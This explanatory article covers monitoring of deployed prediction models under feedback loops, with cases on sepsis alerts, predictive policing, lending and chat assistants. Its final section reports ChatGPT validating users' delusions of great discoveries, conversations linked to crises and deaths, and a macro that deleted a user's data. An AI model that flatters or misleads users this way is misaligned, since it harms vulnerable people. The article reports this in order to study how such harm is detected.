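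Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's risk estimates are correct both before and after launch, the model has not changed patients' outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the treatment does nothing for the patients whose care changed. The proof covers only the same simple setting; with more patient characteristics, benefit to some patients could cancel out harm to others with the same score. Still, a hospital that requires its model to stay calibrated may reject models that help patients. According to the paper, US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mostly on predictive performance.

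### Learning from untreated patients

After launch, an auditor can check the alert's predictions against patients whom doctors did not treat, because treatment has not altered their outcomes. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of falling ill without treatment. Doctors act on the alert for 80 of them, and 8 of the other 20 fall ill. Each patient had a one in five chance of going untreated, so inverse probability weighting counts each untreated patient as five. The 8 cases then count as 40 out of 100, which matches the 40% risk.

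The estimate assumes that doctors had no unrecorded reason for choosing those 80. If they left the 20 healthiest-looking patients untreated and only 4 of them fell ill, the estimate would be 20% and the model would again seem to overestimate the risk. The model would be hardest to check if doctors trusted it completely and treated all 100, because positivity would fail and there would be no untreated patients to count.

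A correct estimate from untreated patients gives the risk without treatment. This may differ slightly from the risk without an alert, because doctors treat some patients without being alerted. If they would have treated 20 of the 100 patients anyway, and 40 of the 100 still fell ill, the risk without an alert would be 40% and the risk without treatment about 44%. An auditor needs to know which of these risks the developers meant the model to predict.

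#### A running sum of errors

A hospital also wants to know soon after a model starts to fail. Two studies by overlapping teams adapt a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In a simple version, $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ falls ill and 0 if not, $\hat p_i$ is the predicted risk, and the statistic after $t$ patients is

$$C_t = \max_{s \le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}\left(Y_i - \hat p_i\right)\right|.$$

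A patient with a predicted risk of 40% adds 0.6 to the sum by falling ill and subtracts 0.4 by staying well. Over many patients, these amounts roughly cancel if the prediction is right. If the true risk rises to 50%, the sum grows by about 10 for every 100 patients, while chance typically moves it by about 5. Since nobody knows when the change began, the method computes the sum from every starting point $s$ and raises an alarm when the largest sum exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the researchers simulate outcomes for a model that has not deteriorated and choose a value that only, say, 10% of the simulated runs ever cross.

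#### Ordinary or randomized treatment

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Doctors can book a follow-up appointment or not, and the model predicts the risk for each option. The researchers compared three things to monitor, using either doctors' ordinary decisions or randomized ones:

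| What the method monitors | Assumptions with doctors' ordinary decisions | Assumptions with randomized decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-risk and low-risk predictions that prove right | Positivity, no unrecorded reasons | Positivity |
| The same shares within chosen groups | Positivity, no unrecorded reasons | Positivity |
| Whether predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient | No unrecorded reasons | None |

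The first two methods use weighting. With ordinary decisions, they also need a preliminary study of how doctors respond to the model. The third needs no weights because it compares each prediction with the outcome under the option the patient received.

In the simulations, the model suddenly became less accurate after 500 patients. A method that ignored the effect of treatment raised an alarm fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the precision it measured had already dropped when doctors began using the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change.

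Randomizing sped up detection when the change affected outcomes after a follow-up appointment, which doctors booked less often, but slowed it down when the change affected outcomes without one. Randomized bookings still tended to follow the model's advice. If the model predicted that an appointment would cut a patient's risk by 50 percentage points, the simulated doctors booked one 95% of the time without randomization and 73% of the time with it. Randomization would therefore reduce the weight given to such a patient who went without an appointment from about 21 to 3.7.

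Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions, using doctors' ordinary decisions, would be a reasonable choice for this model. But the simulated doctors based their decisions only on the predictions, so the assumption that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions was true by design. Real doctors also see the patient, so they may have reasons that aren't recorded.

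#### Allowing for a constant bias

An earlier study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), offers an alternative for cases where doctors have unrecorded reasons for treating patients. Its method monitors only untreated patients and assumes that the bias from doctors' choices stays the same over time. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of falling ill without treatment, but only 30% of the untreated ones fall ill because doctors treat those who look worst. If that figure later rises to 38% and the ten-point gap has not changed, the true risk has risen to 48%. The auditor can detect the eight-point rise without knowing the size of the gap.

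The gap may change just as the model fails, because doctors who notice the failure may start to rely more on their own judgement. When the researchers simulated both changes at once, the method's chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%. They considered this unlikely in practice, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

Doctors' trust in the model also delayed the alarm. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model's errors were concentrated among high-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with more sceptical doctors, because few of those patients remained untreated. Feng and colleagues suggest that such hospitals may need to collect extra data, for example by randomly withholding the model's advice where that is ethical.

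The study's motivating example is sepsis, but its real data concern nausea after surgery. The researchers trained a model on records from the University of California, San Francisco, and monitored it from December 2019. The running sum began to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. This is plausible, since the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. But no doctor had seen the model's predictions, so the test could not show whether the method works when an alert prompts treatment.

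The researchers also tried a version retrained every ten patients, and it raised no alarm. This is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because they didn't start monitoring that version until October 2020, months after the apparent change.

### Sepsis models that follow the doctor

Doctors' actions can also influence the predictions. Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, sells a widely used sepsis model whose first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may go up, and the model will seem to have predicted what the doctor already suspected.

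Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

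| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so random alerts would have had about the same precision as the model's early ones. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

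Some of the drop in Michigan had causes other than copying doctors. Early predictions are harder because they rest on less information, and the performance of a simpler model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may also have contributed. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score the model had produced up to the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, so they probably had more time to reach a high score by chance.

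The scoring method can greatly change a model's measured AUROC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version of Epic's model when using the highest score per stay, and 0.62 when counting every prediction separately.

Counting only early predictions does not remove the effect of the alerts. If an early alert leads a doctor to prevent sepsis, the alert still counts as a false alarm.

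#### Live alerts and silent running

The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The model was sending live alerts at the time, which could have made it look better than it was. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted these orders could therefore help a patient with failing organs meet the definition. This bias is the opposite of the one in the infection example, where treatment made correct predictions look false.

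Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it was limited, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Steady rates are only partly reassuring, since any recorded cases the alerts added could have offset cases they prevented. They also found that the second version outperformed the first at every site. But the first version was running in the background and only the second was sending alerts, so any bias from the alerts would have favoured the second.

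Running a model silently avoids this bias. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, for which the second version's scores were stored but not shown to doctors. With a similar definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.89. It was no lower for predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate test. The hospitals in the two studies differ, but the similar results suggest that live alerts were not the main reason for the model's apparent accuracy.

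Running the alerts silently cannot fix the definition of sepsis, though. In both studies, a patient counted as a case only if a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered a culture and antibiotics.

### Withholding some alerts at random

A hospital could measure both the accuracy and the benefit of its alerts by withholding a random share of them. Suppose 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of falling ill would trigger an alert, and the hospital withholds it for 100 of them. If about 40 of those 100 fall ill, that confirms the prediction to within about ten percentage points. If about 180 of the other 900 fall ill, or 20%, the alerts have reduced the risk by about 20 percentage points. Because the hospital withheld the alerts at random, this comparison is fair even if doctors have unrecorded reasons for treating some patients.

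Withholding alerts leads to about 20 additional illnesses among the patients without them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* compares the practice to a randomized trial that never ends or keeps recurring. Once doctors rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, withholding its output may endanger patients or unfairly deprive them of attention.

This objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the alerts help, but hospitals often adopt them without such evidence. Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model by August 2025, but their own study was not designed to measure the model's effect on deaths. Such alerts can be tested in randomized trials. The same paper cites a 2022 trial by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, which tested whether a sepsis warning system in an emergency department led to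 faster antibiotics.

Hospitals can also reduce the harm to patients by randomizing only near the threshold. A hospital that sends alerts above a 30% risk has presumably judged that at this level the benefit of an alert barely outweighs the false alarms and unnecessary antibiotics. Whether an alert goes out should therefore matter little for patients with a risk between 28% and 32%. The hospital could withhold some alerts just above the threshold and send some just below it. But this would not show whether the model still works for patients with a 70% risk, and it is harmless only if the hospital chose the threshold well.

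Hospitals can also introduce the alerts in one ward after another, in random order. Few hospitals can train all their staff at once, so some wards would have to wait anyway. The comparison between wards ends when the last one receives the alerts, so it cannot detect whether the model deteriorates two years later. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a related design, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and others do not.

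Running an alert system silently before launch doesn't take an existing service away from patients, but it measures only accuracy, and only until launch. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. Even before launch, silent tests may be less common than they should be. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (2026) notes that most articles in the collection it introduces did not address silent testing or prospective trials.

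Hospitals could instead monitor patients' outcomes without changing the alerts. Liu and colleagues cite before-and-after comparisons in which deaths fell after hospitals introduced a different sepsis system. Deaths matter more to patients than AUROC does, but they can also fall because of new staff, other policies or a milder flu season.

When a hospital updates a model, it can choose at random whether the old or new version sends the alerts for each patient, so every patient is still covered by one of them. The four health systems could have done this when they replaced the first version of Epic's model with the second. The comparison would have shown whether patients did better with the new version, though not what their risk would have been without any alerts.

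## Police patrols and loans: retraining on records the system produced

A hospital alert can change whether a patient falls ill, but the hospital usually records the outcome either way. Police forecasts and credit models also affect which outcomes get recorded. Officers record crimes in the places a forecast sends them, and a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants its model accepted. If developers retrain the model on those records, an early mistake can affect the data they would need to correct it.

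### How a patrol enters the forecast

PredPol, a US company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that divides a city into boxes about 150 metres wide and forecasts crime in each. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula, which seismologists developed for earthquake aftershocks. The expected rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$ is

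$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)},$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's long-run rate and $t_n^i$ are the times of its recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast, and the increase then fades. Suppose a box has a long-run rate of 0.02 crimes a day, and each new crime adds 0.03, an amount that halves every week. The day after a crime, the forecast is about 0.047, more than double the usual rate.

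The formula treats a burglary that a resident reported the same as marijuana that an officer found on patrol. The burglary would probably have been recorded wherever the patrol went, but the marijuana was recorded because the patrol went there. An officer sent to a box because of its high forecast may therefore find something that raises the forecast again.

For some offences, the records depend mostly on where and how hard the police look. Isaac's *Human in the Loop* (2018) cites a study of arrests for possessing marijuana in public in New York City. These arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy, and shifted from transit stations and tourist areas towards public housing.

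### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested what PredPol's published algorithm would do with such records. They chose drug crime because a national health survey provided an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

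Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have targeted each box. It mostly picked the places that already appeared most often in the records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

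Until then, the algorithm had only reproduced a pattern in the data. To study feedback, the researchers added 20% more recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and included them in the data for the next day's forecast. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted boxes grew steadily compared with a run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, but doesn't measure how much more they find.

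Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum answers the first objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked. The reply is that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. An unusual local concentration of drug use, which a national survey would miss, is unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests. In response to the second objection, Isaac cites emails in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the software could predict drug crime.

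Oakland never used the software because its police turned it down, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. Evidence from real deployments came later, when The Markup (2021) and the news site Gizmodo analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of US law enforcement agencies. They found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that the software targeted and those it did not. Their analysis cannot separate the effect of feedback from differences that were already in the records, or from real differences in crime.

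### Two districts with the same crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, use a simple model to isolate the feedback. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each morning an officer draws a ball, goes to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

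Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, and an officer has a 10% chance each day of finding a crime in either district. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will on average spend 600 days in A and find 60 crimes, and spend 400 days in B and find 40. The records still show 60% of crime in A, so they seem to confirm the forecast that decided where the officer patrolled.

In any single run, the share drifts depending on the first few chance finds and then settles. Ensign and colleagues use the known result that the final share in such an urn follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting from six and four balls, the final share is within five percentage points of an even split in only about 20% of runs, and A ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols in about one run in six.

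A longer history makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. If the urn starts with 600 red balls and 400 black ones, A's final share will almost certainly be between 57% and 63%. So when crime is equal, the loop preserves the original gap indefinitely rather than steadily widening it.

If crime rates differ even slightly between the two districts, the model eventually sends every patrol to one of them. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, the chance of finding a crime is 10% in A and 11% in B, and B's long-run share of patrols is 100%. Getting there can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and random variation is ignored, B's share reaches two-thirds only after about 30,000 recorded crimes.

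This happens faster when crime rates differ more between districts or when the model keeps records for less time, and PredPol discards old records. The researchers simulated two Oakland districts, removing 1% of the balls from the model each day. One district had 56.7% of the estimated drug crime across the two, but over 1,000 days the model moved towards sending all the patrols there.

### Discounting crimes where patrols are frequent

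The correction is to keep only some of the crimes that officers discover. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. In the first example, patrols go to A 60% of the time, so a crime found in A has a 40% chance of entering the records, while one found in B has a 60% chance:

| Over 1,000 days | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
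| Days with a patrol | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 60 | 40 |
| Share of finds kept | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes recorded | 24 | 24 |

The recorded crimes are now equal, as they should be. Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer without discarding any records, since 60/0.6 and 40/0.4 are both 100. Ensign and colleagues point out this connection. They also applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm by filtering its input, leaving the algorithm itself unchanged. In simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the true ratio but were still noisy.

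The correction works only if every district has a known chance of a patrol. The simulation ensured this by sending the officer to each district with a probability proportional to its forecast. The version of PredPol that police tested in Los Angeles instead gave officers a map of the 20 highest-ranked boxes in their area. A box ranked 21st had no chance of selection, which violates positivity just as a fixed threshold does. Officers still passed through other boxes while answering calls, but nobody had set the probabilities of those visits. To use the correction, a police force could choose some of its boxes at random.

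Weighting by the chance of a patrol also requires visits to reveal crime equally well everywhere. If officers search more pedestrians in A than in B, they will find more crimes per visit in A even when crime is equal, and the weighting will not remove that difference from the records.

### Crimes that residents report

Police databases also contain crimes that residents report, which do not require a nearby patrol. If A and B have equal crime and residents report it at the same rate, these reports gradually return the urn to an even split.

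When crime is unequal, reports weaken the loop without ending it. Suppose A has twice as much crime as B and should therefore get 67% of the patrols. If the model learned only from discovered crimes, A would end up with all the patrols. If it gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula in Ensign and colleagues implies a final share of 73%. Reports arrive from both districts every day, but the crimes the officer discovers still come disproportionately from A. For the two Oakland districts, the same formula gives about 60% instead of 56.7%, so most of the problem disappears there. Discounting discovered crimes while counting reported ones in full can remove the rest.

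These results assume that residents report crime equally often everywhere, but reporting rates vary. A long-running US study that Isaac cites found that victims reported only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes, and that non-white victims were less likely to report. In Milwaukee, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Reporting can also depend slightly on policing levels. In a study of 26 large cities, 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Discounting discovered crimes does not correct these biases, because they are in the residents' reports.

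### What the field trials measured

The main field trial ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013 and covered crimes that victims usually report: burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. For every day of the trial, Mohler and colleagues had PredPol's algorithm and a police analyst each prepare a map. They then chose at random which map to give the officers, who did not know that there were two kinds.

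The algorithm forecast crime more accurately than the analysts did. In one division, the researchers compared each method's accuracy on days when officers were using the other's map, which avoids much of the effect of the patrols. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%. With an average amount of patrol time, the algorithm's maps were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime. The analysts' maps were associated with a 3.5% drop, which could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to show that the algorithm's effect was larger.

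If patrols prevent crime, they also work against the feedback loop, since a targeted box will have fewer new crimes to record. The urn model leaves out this effect. When officers patrolled the algorithm's boxes, the share of crimes inside them fell from 4.7% to 3.9%, as one would expect if patrols deterred thieves. But the counts were only 46 and 38 crimes, so this drop too could be due to chance.

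Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the same trial to compare arrests by ethnic group. Across the three divisions as a whole, total arrests and the share from each group were about the same on both kinds of day. Inside the forecast boxes, arrests nearly doubled. The table adds up their figures for the three divisions, after their adjustment for one division's smaller number of algorithm days:

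| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

The groups' shares of arrests did not differ significantly between the analyst's boxes and the algorithm's, but the numbers are small. In the Southwest division, where most of these arrests took place, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 higher, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial shift.

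Brantingham and colleagues attribute the additional arrests to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. An officer who finds drugs on someone may add both an arrest and a crime to the records, which weakens this ratio as evidence. However, officers spent only about a tenth more time in the algorithm's boxes, so extra searching alone is unlikely to have doubled the arrests.

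Arrests also make up only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's about 1.5 million contacts with the public each year. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. They also note that they cannot tell from their results whether arrests were already biased, because they compared the algorithm only with analysts who worked from the same police records.

The trial also could not detect a feedback loop. The algorithm retrained daily on the past year's crimes, including those recorded on the analyst's days. If patrols on one day inflated the forecast, it would remain in use on later days, both the algorithm's and the analyst's. Researchers could detect this only by assigning whole districts to use or not use the software for several years, then comparing the forecasts with a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

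The loop should be strong for drug offences, which officers mostly discover, and weak for burglaries, which victims report, so the Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles trial do not really contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that pessimism may be warranted if forecasts use arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

The benefits of such forecasts also remain uncertain. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Brantingham and Mohler, who both worked on the original trial, co-founded PredPol and served as directors. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* reports that a randomized trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* found a reduction when marked police cars patrolled the forecast areas, but not with its other approaches.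 The experiment had little statistical power because few crimes occurred in such small areas.

### Retraining until the forecast is stable

A lender's model can affect borrowers as well as records. Suppose a lender charges more when it expects more defaults, and higher charges cause more people to default, so that a predicted default rate of $p$ leads to an actual rate of 6% plus $0.4p$. A first prediction of 5% leads to a rate of 8%. The lender retrains and predicts 8%, which leads to 9.2%, and the next round leads to 9.68%. The predictions approach 10%, where prediction and outcome agree because 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%.

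Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020, which Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate. Let $\theta_t$ be the model in use at round $t$, and $D(\theta_t)$ the population after it has responded to that model. Repeated retraining chooses the next model to minimize the average error $\ell$ on that population:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\right].$$

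The result depends on three numbers. The first, $\epsilon$, is how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. The second, $\beta$, is how strongly a change in the data can affect the slope of the error, which determines where the best model lies. The third, $\gamma$, is how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one. If $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most that factor. In the loan example, with squared error, the factor is 0.4, and the distance from 10% shrinks from 5 points to 2, then 0.8, then 0.32.

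A stable model is accurate for the population it creates, but it need not benefit anyone. The lender's prediction of 10% is correct partly because the lender charges for a risk of 10%. The theorem also assumes that the lender observes the outcomes of everyone, including people it refused a loan.

### Two types of applicant

Valdrighi and colleagues show how badly retraining can go without those outcomes. In their example, 90% of applicants are of type −1, 10% are of type +1, and all would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, ranging from 0 to a maximum $B$. It gives an applicant of type $x$ a score of $\theta x$, converts the score into a probability of repayment, and accepts anyone whose probability is at least 50%.

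With $\theta = 0$, everyone has a probability of 50%. Raising $\theta$ above 0 increases the probability for type +1 and lowers it for type −1. Since type −1 is far more common, a lender that observed everyone's repayment would choose $\theta = 0$ and accept everyone.

Suppose the first model has a small positive $\theta$, such as 0.1. It gives type −1 applicants a 47.5% probability of repaying and rejects them all. The lender sees only the type +1 borrowers, who all repay, and retraining on their records pushes $\theta$ to its maximum, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the new model predicts that 99.3% of type +1 will repay and 0.7% of type −1. The lender refuses nine applicants in ten, all of whom would have repaid, and every later retraining will repeat the mistake.

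The applicants in this example never respond to the model, so selective labels alone cause the failure. The lender has no reason to suspect a problem, because its predictions for accepted applicants are almost perfect. The model is unrealistically crude, since it can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. A more flexible model might do better, but it still could not learn anything about type −1 from accepted applicants of type +1.

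Lending differs from patrols. A lender that accepts a bad applicant eventually sees the default and can correct the model, but if it rejects a good one, it doesn't find out that the applicant would have repaid. Retraining on accepted applicants therefore tends to correct mistaken acceptances but not mistaken rejections. The same can happen when a tax model is trained on audits that earlier versions selected.

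### Assuming the worst about rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep rejected applicants in the training data and put bounds on their chance of repaying. For each one, the method assumes roughly whichever end of the range makes the candidate model's error larger. This is the worst case for the model's accuracy, not for the lender's profits. Suppose a rejected applicant's chance of repaying is somewhere between 20% and 60%. If the candidate model predicts 30%, the method evaluates it as if the true chance were 60%. If it predicts 80%, the method uses 20%. Extreme predictions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen therefore become costly. (The actual formula is a smooth approximation of this rule, which makes the model easier to fit.)

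The bounds come from similar applicants whom the lender accepted, now or in the past. The lender assumes that the chance of repaying changes by at most a constant, $L$, for each unit of difference between two applicants. If $L$ is 0.15 and 55% of accepted applicants with a certain profile repay, a rejected applicant one unit away has a 40% to 70% chance of repaying. At two units, the range is 25% to 85%.

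The researchers prove that this keeps the model within a fixed distance of the stable model that full information would produce, though the model may never settle. In the earlier loan example, if missing outcomes shifted each retrained prediction by at most one percentage point, the predictions would end up within about 1.7 percentage points of 10%, since 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7.

The method was tested in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 loan applicants in each of 400 rounds. Being accepted for a loan raised the scores of people who were likely to repay and lowered the scores of those who were not. The lender also tried to keep its average scores similar for Black and white applicants. The method's error was close to that of a model with access to every outcome, and it came closer to the stable model than the other methods tested.

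Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further from the stable model than retraining with full information. Adding accepted applicants from the previous two rounds hardly helped, because those rounds had excluded mostly the same people. A doubly robust method performed very poorly, probably because a fixed threshold gives rejected applicants no chance of being observed. The method that Chang and Wiens designed for untested patients did better. In two settings where the population responded more strongly, its error matched that of the model with full information, although it stayed further from the stable model.

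For the main results, the researchers gave the method the correct value of $L$, which a real lender would not know. Setting it 50% too high or too low barely changed the error. With the low value, the model came closer to the stable one because the bounds were narrower. But bounds that are too narrow may exclude the truth, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed threshold cannot learn $L$ from accepted applicants alone. The lender's records would look the same whether repayment dropped gradually or suddenly among applicants below the threshold.

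### Accepting some applicants at random

A lender can avoid this assumption by accepting a random share of the applicants its model would reject. Suppose the model rejects 4,000 people, and the lender accepts 200 of them at random. If 150 repay, the estimated repayment rate among all 4,000 is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. When the lender retrains the model, it can use inverse probability weighting so that these 200 represent all 4,000.

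If each repaid loan earns $300 and each default costs $2,000, this experiment loses $55,000, but it can uncover groups that the model wrongly rejects. Lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 87%. Suppose 40 of the 200 borrowers have no credit history and 38 of them repay, or 95%. The confidence interval runs from 83% to 99%, which includes the break-even rate, so the lender would need more such loans to be sure that lending to this group is profitable.

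Valdrighi and colleagues used random acceptance only to estimate $L$. They deliberately aimed for a cautious upper limit, so small samples gave values far above the true 0.15:

| Applicants accepted at random | Average estimate of L |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.457 |
| 1,000 | 0.331 |
| 2,000 | 0.287 |
| 10,000 | 0.207 |

The estimate from 200 acceptances allowed an applicant one unit away from an accepted one to differ by up to 46 percentage points in either direction, which is too loose a limit to be of much use. With the estimate from 2,000 acceptances, the model's error was only 0.001 higher than with the correct value, though the model ended further from the stable one. Both estimates also assumed a repayment curve that the simulated population did not follow exactly.

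The researchers did not test the simpler alternative of training directly on those 2,000 applicants with inverse probability weights. This would not require choosing a value of $L$ or assuming a curve, but a sample of 2,000 may by chance include very few applicants of any particular kind. The two approaches could be combined, using random acceptances to learn about rejected applicants in general and bounds to limit the model's confidence about the rarer kinds.

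Random acceptance would have to continue for as long as the lender keeps retraining, because each new model can change who applies and how they behave. It can harm borrowers as well as the lender, since a borrower who defaults can end up with a worse credit score. The lender could limit the harm by offering smaller loans or by accepting more people just below the threshold than far below it. Weighting can correct for these unequal acceptance rates as long as everyone keeps some known chance of acceptance.

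## Chat assistants: estimating harm from selected conversations

A company that runs a chat assistant has the text of its users' conversations but rarely learns what the users did afterwards, whereas a lender that accepts some applicants at random eventually learns whether they repaid. A person or another AI model therefore has to read the conversation to judge whether the assistant did harm. People can read only a tiny share of what hundreds of millions of users write, so most evidence of harm depends on how a conversation came to someone's attention.

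### How harmful conversations come to light

Some conversations reach reviewers because a classifier picked them. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes an automatic system and trained reviewers that look for signs that a teenager may be at risk of serious self-harm. In rare cases, OpenAI notifies the parents. A classifier misses whatever it scores too low, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

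A classifier also misses any harm that nobody designed it to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe.

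Those users were not complaining. People complain or press the thumbs-down button only if they notice a problem, and a user whom the chatbot has convinced that they made a great discovery may be delighted.

OpenAI has tried to find problems that users do not report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the company's rules for the model's behaviour. They are therefore a good place to search, but most violations probably occur in other conversations. For example, if moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely to break the rules, they contain only about a tenth of all violations.

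In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The judge could identify the mistake because the user came back, annoyed, and described the lost data. If the user had given up, the conversation would have ended with what looked like a helpful answer.

Journalists can learn what happened after a conversation. *The New York Times* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But reporters mostly hear about severe cases, and only if someone connects the crisis with the chatbot and is willing to talk about it.

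### Two measures from social media

Social media companies have published figures on harmful content for years, and two of Meta's measures show how much the choice of measure matters. The first is the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines it as the number of items the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Harmful posts that nobody found appear in neither number. In this invented example, the rate improves while the problem gets worse:

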